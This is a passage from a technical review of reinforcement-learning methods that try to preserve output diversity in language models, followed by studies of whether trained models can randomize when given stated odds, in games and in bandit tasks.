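Scaling the reward this way amounts to imitation. The scaled objective is the sum of π(y) × r̄(y)/π(y), which is the same for every policy because π(y) cancels. The method works because it holds the divisor fixed when calculating the gradient. The result equals the gradient of Σ r̄(y) ln π(y). In the guessing task, this sum is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p), the quantity an imitator maximizes when it learns from a record of right answers.

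A KL penalty has little effect here because the target is already spread out. With β = 0.1 and an even reference model, it moves the resting point only from 60% to 59%.

Sinha and colleagues compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four regions, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. The distance between the policy's distribution and the reward-proportional target was 0.028 for GRPO and 0.003 for IPS-GRPO. In four dimensions the advantage was much smaller, with distances of 0.00052 for GRPO and 0.00037 for IPS-GRPO. Both methods used an entropy bonus.

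They then trained language models on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have many valid answers, all of them known. They measured the share of valid answers that each trained model produced within a fixed number of samples. Models trained with IPS-GRPO produced 43.9% on a causal inference task, 90.0% on reconstructing three-dimensional structures and 60.7% on a task about Boolean rules. Models trained with GRPO produced 16.0%, 31.6% and 9.5% on the same tasks.

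In a search for drug-like molecules limited to 10,000 evaluations, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 distinct molecules that scored above 0.85, while REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, found 418. At a lower threshold of 0.80, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 and REINVENT found 5,695.

The HypoSpace gains depend heavily on group size and ε. The 43.9% result on causal inference came from groups of 16 with ε = 0.2, the best of 15 combinations. With groups of four, IPS-GRPO found 17.6%, barely more than GRPO's 16.0%. With groups of 32 and ε = 0.2, it found 25.6%. The researchers describe a trade-off in which larger groups estimate frequencies better but give rare answers very large weights, but their results don't vary smoothly enough to show a reliable best setting.

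The minimum ε also limits the spread that the method can maintain. At ε = 0.2, the correction stops favouring rare answers once every answer has a probability below 20%, so it can keep one answer from dominating but can't make 50 right answers equally likely.

### FlowRL and trajectory balance

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) borrows its method from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which other researchers developed to sample objects such as molecules in proportion to a reward. FlowRL's target is proportional to π_ref(y) exp[r(y)/β] rather than to the reward itself. This Gibbs distribution is also the best policy under a KL penalty.

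A policy equals that distribution when the following quantity is zero for every answer:

ln Z + ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β

Calculating the normalizing term Z exactly would require scoring every possible response, so FlowRL trains a small network to estimate ln Z from the prompt. For each prompt, the main model generates eight responses, and FlowRL standardizes their rewards within the group, as GRPO does. It then computes the quantity above for each response, squares it to get the trajectory balance loss, and adjusts both the main model and the small network to reduce that loss.

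Zhu and colleagues prove that, for the policy, FlowRL's expected gradient is equivalent to that of minimizing reverse KL to the target distribution. GRPO with a KL penalty also minimizes reverse KL to a target, so the difference between "matching" and "maximizing" is partly a matter of β, the weight on the penalty. FlowRL multiplies rewards by 15, which corresponds to β = 1/15, or about 0.067. Many GRPO runs use 0.001 or no penalty.

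FlowRL's target is still far from probability matching. In the guessing task with an even reference model, β = 1/15 puts 95.3% of the probability on A. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation of about 0.49 raises that to 99.8%.

FlowRL also divides the log-probability terms by the number of tokens, because long responses otherwise cause unstable updates. This makes the target even sharper for long responses. If all responses are 1,000 tokens long, the log-ratio between a right and a wrong response must be 1,000 times as large to bring the loss to zero, which leaves almost no probability for wrong responses. Right responses of equal length keep their reference proportions, but when right responses as a whole gain probability, longer ones gain more. For example, if the probability of a short one doubles, the probability of one twice as long should quadruple.

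Zhu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B, the larger of two models, averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with FlowRL, compared with 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, 3.2 points higher than with GRPO and 3.7 points higher than with PPO. FlowRL also did best on three programming benchmarks. When a language model rated how varied the solutions were, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best method.

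The GRPO baseline may have been weak. In these experiments, GRPO lowered the larger model's score on the Minerva benchmark from 27.0% to 19.0%. It brought the smaller model to 57.1% on MATH-500. Lv and colleagues reached 75.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and clean rewards, though their set-up differed.

Other groups haven't reproduced FlowRL's lead. In the grid test by Sinha and colleagues, FlowRL collapsed onto one peak, as GRPO did, and ended up equally far from the target. FlowRL's own target gives the four symmetric peaks equal probability, so the collapse came from the training rather than the target. On HypoSpace, FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues, who blame reverse KL for mode collapse, measured an average of 40.2% on mathematics for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO. All these researchers were comparing FlowRL with their own methods, which they had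 some reason to tune more carefully.

### Replacing the learned normalizer

FlowRL's extra network may not contribute anything. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the network's output with random numbers, and Qwen2.5-7B's average mathematics accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% with the trained network.

Policy gradient theory would suggest this. When the policy learns from its own samples, ln Z acts as a baseline because it has the same value for every response to a prompt. A poor estimate of ln Z therefore adds variance but barely changes the average update. In a FlowRL training log, Liu and colleagues found that the gradient's size exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps.

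GFlowRL estimates ln Z by averaging r(y)/β + ln π_ref(y) − ln π(y) over the group of sampled responses. Subtracting this average gives the same kind of advantage as a KL-penalized policy gradient with a group baseline, apart from the length correction. GFlowRL also limits how much each response's error can affect an update, with a looser limit in one direction than the other. Without that limit, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 37.0%.

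GFlowRL scored 40.9% on the 7-billion-parameter model, higher than FlowRL. A language-model judge also rated its solutions more varied, giving them 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. But two of GFlowRL's developers also worked on FlowRL, and the mathematics scores for GRPO, PPO and FlowRL are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the comparison isn't an independent check of FlowRL's gains. Liu and colleagues do report new failures of FlowRL, which didn't converge on a task with noisier rewards or on two larger models. GFlowRL trained stably in these cases.

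### An even split over good answers

When two right answers earn the same reward, the Gibbs distribution preserves the reference model's preference between them. MARA, the modified reward that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, removes that preference. It works like this:

1. Decide which sampled answers are good, using a minimum reward.
2. Among the good answers, pick the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor.
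3. Give every other good answer the anchor's reward plus β ln [π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(answer)].
4. Leave the rewards of the remaining answers unchanged, and train with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the reference model names France 40% of the time and Portugal 20%, and both answers are correct. With β = 0.01, Portugal's reward becomes 1 + 0.01 × ln 2, or about 1.007. That small bonus doubles Portugal's weight in the Gibbs distribution, which makes the two answers equally likely.

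GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved diversity in language models and in a model that designs molecules, without a loss of quality.

MARA does not make the answers in the guessing task more even. A and B have the same reference probability, so the bonus is zero and the target is the ordinary Gibbs distribution. Only a version that used the average rewards, and treated 0.4 as good enough, would produce a 50/50 split.

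### Matching within a group of samples

Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, avoids the normalizing term by comparing only the responses in one group. It turns their rewards into target shares with a softmax, and turns the model's average log-probability per token for each response into a second set of shares. The training loss is the GRPO loss plus λ times the mean squared difference between the two sets.

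The softmax for this target is applied to noisy rewards before they are averaged. Suppose a group contains one A and one B, and the softmax has a temperature of 1. If A wins and B loses, the target shares are 73% for A and 27% for B, and if B wins, the shares are reversed. Across many rounds of the guessing task, the average target for A is 54.6%, slightly less than the 55.0% from averaging the rewards first. The GRPO term still pushes towards A, so the final policy depends on λ.

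DMPO's main test was a set of optimization problems, such as finding short routes, where the reward measured how close each solution came to a strong reference solution. It led on the text problems, and on a version with images it scored 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On mathematics it averaged 44.5%, two points above GRPO.

These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's during training. Li and colleagues interpret this as "structured diversity", but they would need to count distinct solutions to confirm it. The matching term alone scored 38.5% on the image problems, about the same as GRPO, so the improvement seems to require both terms.

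### Filtering the original model

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define the target as the original model with its wrong answers removed. If that model outputs France 40% of the time, Portugal 20% and Italy 40%, and only Italy is wrong, the target is two-thirds France and one-third Portugal. Rare right answers remain rare, but training shouldn't make them rarer relative to common right ones.

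Their algorithm, α-DPG, samples responses from the current policy and verifies them. It uses the samples to estimate how often the original model is right, which gives the target probability of each response. Each response then receives a score of

(target probability / current probability)^(1−α) − 1

up to a maximum of 10. The method subtracts the average score of the other responses to the prompt and makes a policy gradient update.

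The parameter α controls how strongly the score favours right answers that have become too rare. Suppose training has moved the policy to 90% France and 10% Portugal. With α = 0.5, France scores −0.14 and Portugal +0.83, so the update moves the probabilities back towards two-thirds and one-third. With α = 0.999, the scores are −0.0003 and +0.0012, so the update barely favours either answer. A wrong answer always scores −1, so at such a high α the method behaves like ordinary reward training.

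α-DPG minimizes forward KL when α is 0 and approaches reverse KL as α approaches 1. If the policy is flexible enough and the verifier is accurate, all these settings have the same optimum.

If the verifier's verdicts are random, α changes the resting point as well. Setting the average scores equal gives a policy proportional to

π_ref(y) × r̄(y)^(1/(1−α))

as long as the maximum score doesn't come into play. In the guessing task with an even reference model, A's probability is 60% at α = 0, 69% at α = 0.5 and 98% at α = 0.9. So with noisy rewards, α moves the policy along the scale from matching to maximizing.

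Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks whether a proof is valid. They used about 10,000 training problems and 200 test problems, and compared pass@1 with pass@256. The GRPO model scored well above the original model at pass@1, but the original model scored higher by pass@16. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

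α-DPG had the highest pass@256 of all the methods when α was 0.25, and it still improved on the original model's pass@1. At α = 0.995 and above, its pass@1 was level with ordinary reward training, and pass@256 was usually better. No setting was best on both measures. The researchers tested only one model and one kind of task, and they report that without the cap on scores, training is unstable when α is 0.5 or lower.

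### Maximum likelihood from sampled answers

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents MaxRL, an algorithm based on the extra weight that log-likelihood gives to rarely solved prompts. In its simplest form, the model writes N responses to a prompt, and the update sums the gradients of the successful ones and divides by the number of successes, rather than by N as in ordinary policy gradient training.

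If one response in 16 succeeds, MaxRL gives it 16 times the weight it would have in an average over all 16. If all 16 succeed, the weights are the same. The paper proves that MaxRL's average over successful responses is an unbiased estimate of the first N terms in the series of pass@k gradients that adds up to the log-likelihood gradient. Sampling more responses therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise in its estimate. The practical version also subtracts a baseline and skips prompts with no successes, which ends the series at term N − 1.

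Whether MaxRL matches probabilities in the guessing task depends on where the randomness comes in. If each round has one right answer and the verifier compares the whole group with it, MaxRL with many samples behaves like an imitator and settles where it outputs A 60% of the time, while fewer samples bring it closer to maximizing. The practical version always outputs A with two samples, 80% of the time with three, and about 61% of the time with eight.

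Suppose the verifier draws a separate random verdict for each response, so that two As in the same group can receive different rewards. MaxRL then maximizes the logarithm of the overall success rate, 0.4 + 0.2p. This increases with p, so the best policy always answers A. With large groups, IPS-GRPO settles near 60% A in both cases, because its target depends only on each answer's average reward.

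MaxRL also doesn't protect variety among several right answers to the same prompt. If w is the success rate, the gradient of ln w points in the same direction as the gradient of w. On the question about Spain's neighbours, France would therefore pull ahead of Portugal along the same path as before, but at a different speed.

MaxRL's effect on coverage comes from how it weights prompts during training. With 16 samples, it gives weights of about 14, 2 and 1 to prompts that the model solves 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, while GRPO gives them about 10, 2 and 10. The two methods differ most on prompts that the model already solves almost every time, and the researchers suggest that GRPO's heavy weight on these may contribute to its loss of variety.

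The MaxRL experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems and evaluated on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four. At high values of k, it improved pass@k over the original model in seven of eight cases. The paper claims that MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same chance of including a right answer. This saving requires a perfect verifier to pick the right answer out of the samples.

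The weighting can make a large difference, as a smaller experiment on maze navigation shows. MaxRL with four samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. The researchers ran all these comparisons themselves. MaxRL also handles only rewards of 0 or 1.

### Deciding when two answers are different

IPS-GRPO needs a rule for deciding which responses count as the same answer, because two long responses are almost never identical. If every text counts as a separate answer, each has a share of 1/G in a group of G responses. The method then multiplies all the rewards by G, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this factor, so IPS-GRPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

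Grouping by final answer has the opposite problem. If a mathematics question has one right number, all correct solutions fall into the same group, so the grouping does nothing to preserve different methods of reaching it. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar problem on the grid with 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other. IPS-GRPO visited both goals about equally often but used only a few of the paths to each.

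FlowRL, MARA and α-DPG avoid the grouping rule by working with the probabilities of whole responses. But a target that gives every response equal probability favors ideas that more responses express. On the same grid, a model that chose evenly among all 42 paths would reach the first goal 83% of the time, because more paths lead there.

### When the reward is partly luck

A reward-proportional target works well when a prompt has several fully correct answers and an accurate verifier, because it gives each correct answer the same probability and wrong answers none. If rewards are noisy, the same target makes the model keep varying its answers, even when one answer is rewarded more often. In the guessing task, IPS-GRPO would win 52% of rounds at equilibrium, compared with 60% for a model that always says A.

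The loss can be much larger when there are many wrong answers. Suppose one answer is right and 99 are wrong, and the verifier passes the right answer 80% of the time and each wrong one 10%. The average rewards add up to 0.8 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.7, so a reward-proportional policy gives the right answer only 7.5% of the time. A Gibbs target with β = 1/15 and an even reference model gives the right answer 99.7% of the time.

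The approximations in IPS-GRPO would prevent much of this damage. In a group of 16, no sampled answer can have a share below 1/16, so rare wrong answers don't receive the full correction. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the policy would settle at roughly 50% on the right answer. A minimum share of 0.1 would raise this to about 80%, and a minimum of 0.2 would raise it to nearly 100%.

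These figures for noisy rewards are predictions from the update rules. The direct test, training on two answers with fixed odds, is still missing. It would distinguish the methods, since IPS-GRPO with large groups should settle near 60% and FlowRL above 99%.

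## Whether trained models can randomize when asked

Most tests of randomness in language models use models that are already trained. The experimenter states the odds in the prompt, asks for one choice, and repeats the request in many fresh conversations. If the experimenter asks for A with 60% probability, a model that can randomize will answer A in about 60% of the replies. Matching the odds is the correct response here, although it loses rounds in the guessing task.

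### Coin flips and stated odds

In an early test, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024, *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*) asked several models to flip a coin at temperatures from 0 to 1.5. Llama-3 produced heads in all 660 flips at temperatures up to 1, and a few tails appeared only at 1.5. Gemma and Llama 3.1 never produced tails. People have a milder form of this bias. More than 80% of the sequences they make up begin with heads, but those sequences still include many tails.

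Uneven odds are more informative, because they show whether a model's choices follow the stated probabilities. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested models on prompts to output 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. When that probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro output 1 in only 2 of 100 replies. Its share of 1s stayed near zero for stated probabilities below 50% and jumped to nearly 100% above that, even at a temperature of 2. Seven other models showed the same jump. When the odds were even, Gemini chose some words more often than others, such as "sun" over "moon", but it never output "sun" when the prompt gave that word a 49% chance.

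With three options, the pattern was less consistent. When the prompt gave 0 a 50% chance, 1 a 40% chance and 2 a 10% chance, the share of replies that said 0 ranged from 0% to 100% across five models, so some models settled on an option that wasn't the most likely.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) ran a larger test with nine stated probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100 on three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each prompt named one letter and its probability. Foster varied the letters and their order in the prompt, and collected 480 replies per probability from each open-weight model and 120 from each commercial one. The table gives results for models that reasoned before answering. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the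 share of replies that chose the named letter.

| Model | Named letter's share at a stated 1/3 | Its share at a stated 1/2 | Average error | Average error with a random-number tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 70.0% | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0% | 76.7% | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3.8% | 89.6% | 18.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 62.5% | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.3% | 84.2% | 18.7 | 2.7 |
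| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 50.8% | 15.5 | 3.0 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly at 1/2, would have an average error of 15.4. Four of the six models chose the likelier letter every time the odds were uneven. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, while following the odds would have meant about 166. Gemini chose the named letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% when it came second, which combine to 50.8%, close to the rate for a fair coin.

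### Stating a probability and sampling from it

The same models can usually describe the odds correctly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a 70/30 target and got answer A in all 200 calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it answered 70/30. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Over five targets, the average distance was 0.03 for descriptions. For samples, it was at least 0.43 with all eight prompts, including prompts that warned the model about its bias.

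A completely deterministic policy can describe a distribution perfectly, because it can give the same correct description every time. Sampling from the distribution depends on the probabilities the model assigns to each option. For a model to produce a 70/30 split when it chooses between A and B, their logits have to differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Jang and colleagues found gaps above 14 for some targets, which means the less likely option has a chance of less than one in a million. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, that chance is about one in 1,100. The software still draws every token at random, but the draw almost always gives the same result.

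The gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it also appears in survey research, where some researchers use models to stand in for respondents. When Jang and colleagues put the same survey question to the same imaginary person 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of the question-person pairs. Pooling the answers of 100 imaginary people gave a distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, while asking once for the whole distribution of answers gave a distance of 0.22.

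Rewards for single replies can't teach sampling directly. A grader who sees only the answer A can't tell whether it came from a 70/30 policy or from one that always outputs A. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of replies against the stated odds but haven't tried it.

### A game that calls for a coin flip

In Foster's other experiment, the model had to work out the odds for itself. Two players choose at the same time. With a base prize of $10 and the largest top prize, the payoffs are:

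| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns 20 − 10p on average from Left and 10 + 10p from Right. These are equal only when p = 1/2. If Row played Top more often than that, Column would always play Right, and Row would then do better with Bottom. Column's payoffs don't include the $80 prize, so Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top is one half however large the prize is.

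Row's prize changes Column's equilibrium probabilities instead. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns 10 + 70q from Top and 20 − 10q from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/8. With a top prize of $20, the equilibrium value of q is 1/2, and with a top prize of $40, it is 1/4.

With the largest prize, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies as Row when they reasoned first. Similarly, 96% of the human subjects chose Top in the earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game. If Column notices that Row is predictable and always plays Right, Row earns $10 from Top, compared with an average of $18.75 in equilibrium.

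Choosing Top every time isn't necessarily a failure to randomize, though, because Top is the best reply to any opponent who plays Left more than one time in eight. This argument appears in some of the replies Foster read. The task with stated odds separates choosing a mix from carrying it out, because the model is told which mix to use.

When the top prize was only twice the base prize, every model playing Row chose Top close to 50% of the time overall, because Foster listed Top first in half the prompts and the models almost always picked the first-listed action. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438, Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and the commercial models in at least 348 of 360. Pooling separate training runs can also make consistent choices look random.

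Replies to the same prompt sometimes varied. With the middle prize, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose Top as Row in 64% of replies, and two replies to the same prompt agreed only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for two independent coin flips. When the prize doubled, agreement rose to 98%.

### How reasoning can fix the choice

The open-weight models can answer with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared directly on the same weights. When the stated odds were uneven, Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter in 14.7% of its immediate answers at temperature 1, close to the 17.3% the odds implied. With reasoning, it never chose the less likely letter in 3,840 replies, and its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

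Nemotron's choices also varied less with reasoning. It chose the less likely letter 46 times, down from 1,450 in its immediate answers. But those immediate answers had not followed the odds, since it chose the named letter 56% of the time even when the stated probability was 1%. Reasoning therefore made its choices more accurate as well as less varied, cutting the average error from 29.8 to 18.7. Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in an immediate answer at any temperature up to 1.5, so reasoning could not make its choices less varied.

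Splitting each response into its reasoning and its final answer gives

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

A model's answers can stay spread across A and B in two ways. It can write different arguments in different samples, some leading to A and others to B, or it can write the same argument each time and leave both answers open. Once the text favors A, the chance that the model answers B is close to zero, so if it writes the same argument for A in nearly every sample, nearly all of its answers will be A.

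Many of the replies fit this account. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the game with the two larger prizes. All 28 from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium mix correctly and then gave a reason for choosing one action. Some chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium weight, treating a probability as a reason for a fixed choice. One Gemma reply compared the equilibrium to flipping a coin, continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Written reasoning may not show everything that produced the answer, but turning it on changed how often Qwen3.8 and Nemotron varied their choices.

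A model can also imagine a random draw while it reasons. In a log from *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Llama-3.1 had to produce a 1 with probability 75%. It proposed flipping three fair coins and answering 0 only if all three came up heads, which would give a 1 with probability 87.5% instead of 75%. It then assumed the flips were tails, heads, tails, and so arrived at 1.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. If a model imagined draws like these while reasoning and answered A whenever the number was 60 or below, it would answer A at least 78% of the time, rather than the 60% that even draws would give. Prompts that took GPT-4o through a sampling algorithm step by step lowered its average distance from the target only from 0.52 to 0.48.

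### Earlier choices and a random-number tool

Showing a model its earlier choices brings its averages closer to the stated odds but doesn't make the choices random. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated odds. At 50/50, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with the 50% expected from independent flips. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences.

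When the stated probability was 1/3, Gemma 4 chose the named letter exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. It kept to a fixed count, so anyone who had seen the earlier choices could often predict the next one. The commercial models and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the more likely letter when the odds were uneven.

The same thing happens when a model makes several choices in one response. Yang and Zhang found that the first of two choices followed the usual step, while the second tended to compensate for the first. With ten choices per response, the average came close to the stated probability, but the totals varied too little between responses.

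This may explain why published results on sampling seem to conflict. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when they drew each sample separately, but some passed when they produced a batch in one context. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) found that larger models generate samples well, in some cases fitting the target more closely than a true random sampler does. Such a close fit would be unusual for independent draws but expected from a list balanced to look right.

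An outside source of randomness solves most of the problem. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide how to use it. When the odds were stated, the models used the tool in almost every decision, usually choosing the named letter if the number fell below the stated probability. Average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Even perfect sampling would produce errors of about 1.3 points with 480 replies and 2.5 with 120.

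In the game, nobody told the models to randomize, and some did not use the tool. The table covers Row's choices with the largest prize.

| Model | Chose Top without the tool | Used the tool when available | Chose Top with the tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 1.5% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 37.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 80.3% | 58.3% |
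| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 92.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 55.0% |

Gemma 4 clearly could operate the tool, having used it in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were symmetric. Once the prize grew, its reasoning favoured Top and it rarely used the tool. Foster also calculated how much an opponent could gain by learning each model's habits. Without the tool, the gain was between 16% and 56% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. With the tool, the gain fell to between 4% and 14% for four models and was indistinguishable from zero for Haiku and Luna.

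### Repeated choice between uncertain options

In a bandit task inside one conversation, the prompt doesn't state the odds. The model has to learn them from the outcomes of its earlier choices, which appear in the text. Its weights don't change, so this learning is separate from reward training.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, for 100 rounds. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models chose X in 95% to 98% of rounds at temperature zero. A probability matcher would choose X 75% of the time and collect about 62.5 rewards, compared with 75 for always choosing X. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 averaged 73 and 74, much closer to maximizing than to matching. However, X was always the better planet and the models almost always tried it first, so the result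 doesn't show how well they would have done if Y had been better.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models still settled on one of them. At temperature zero, they chose one planet at least 80 times out of 100 in at least 90% of runs, and DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses. People in an earlier study had split their choices about evenly. DeepSeek also averaged an even split in one setting at temperature 1, but the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points, close to the maximum possible, so most runs must have stayed largely with one planet.

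A model that settles early can lose a lot of reward when there are many options. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models ten buttons with unknown average rewards and 50 presses. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried only 65% of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. The models usually stopped exploring after about ten presses and stayed with the best button they had found. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low.

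The researchers then asked the largest model to use a standard algorithm, called UCB, that gives rarely tried options a bonus. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. Even when the calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. UCB needs no randomness, so an inability to choose randomly can't explain these errors. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the largest one performed nearly as well as the algorithm.

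Results vary more on other tasks. In a card-deck gambling task, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models chose the option with the highest learned value more reliably than people did. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) instead found strong recency, meaning that recent outcomes heavily influenced the models' choices. Between 78% and 91% of those choices agreed with a simple rule based on recent outcomes, a larger share than for people. Recency this strong could be mistaken for probability matching, as it can in people.

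### The same models before and after training

Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one right answer produced or amplified the step they observed, but neither they nor Foster compared models before and after such training. Two other groups tested a model at successive stages of its training.

Jang and colleagues used OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage of training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) used Llama-3.1 and versions of it trained with the Tulu recipe. The OLMo-2 and Tulu recipes both start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate good answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on stored pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning comes last.

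West and Potts had the models play against a program that could read the probabilities the models gave each possible next move and always chose the best counter. The scores below are each model's win percentage minus its loss percentage. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock-paper-scissors and 71.4 at hide-and-seek.

| Last stage of training | OLMo-2, distance from stated odds | Llama-3.1 8B, rock-paper-scissors | Llama-3.1 8B, hide-and-seek | Llama-3.1 70B, rock-paper-scissors | Llama-3.1 70B, hide-and-seek |
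|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | −21.6 | 33.8 | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | −25.4 | −18.2 | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| DPO | 0.411 | −34.9 | −50.0 | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | −40.1 | −55.2 | −33.6 | −33.6 |

Most of the decline came before reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2, reinforcement learning accounts for about 15% of the total increase in distance, and in the larger Llama model it slightly improved the rock-paper-scissors score. Mistral-7B's average distance from the stated odds rose from 0.20 to 0.45 with instruction training, which its developers describe as supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. Imitation alone can have this effect, since a model will learn to answer 7 if the example answers to requests for a random number are usually 7.

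These comparisons don't rule out an effect of reward training either. The stages are cumulative, as Jang and colleagues point out, so reinforcement learning started from a model that had already lost much of its spread and had less left to lose. DPO is also hard to separate from reward training, because it optimizes the same kind of target as reward training with a KL penalty, although it learns from stored answers. Base models aren't reliable samplers either. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their instruction-tuned versions failed on both uneven targets with five options.

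Schmied and colleagues isolated reinforcement learning, but they measured exploration. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on rewards from a pool of 512 bandit problems. The share of buttons the model tried fell at first, but ended 12% higher than before training. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50% to 70%. Reward training can therefore make behaviour more varied when variety earns more reward. But a model could press all ten buttons in the same fixed order in every sample, so trying more buttons doesn't show that it is randomizing.

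The existing tests therefore can't show that reward training causes the failure to randomize. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a base model only with rewards and another only by imitation, and asking both to randomize with the same stated odds before and after training.

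## How much variety is left in the outputs

Users see only the replies drawn from a policy after the sampling settings have changed its probabilities. The same trained model can therefore look deterministic under one user's settings and varied under another's.

### From the policy to the reply

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

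p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

In the 60/40 guessing task, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight 0.1 outputs A about 88% of the time, which is odds of 88/12, or about 7.33. At temperature 2 the odds fall to the square root of 7.33, or about 2.7, and at temperature 0.5 they rise to 7.33², or about 54.

| Temperature | Replies that say A | Replies that say B |
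|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 2 | 73.0% | 27.0% |

The formula breaks down at zero, where the software simply takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding).

A user could get a 60/40 split from this policy only at a temperature of about 4.9, which would ruin the rest of the text. For example, if a suitable token elsewhere in the reply has a probability of 99% and 1,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1% equally, the suitable token's probability drops to 24% even at temperature 2.

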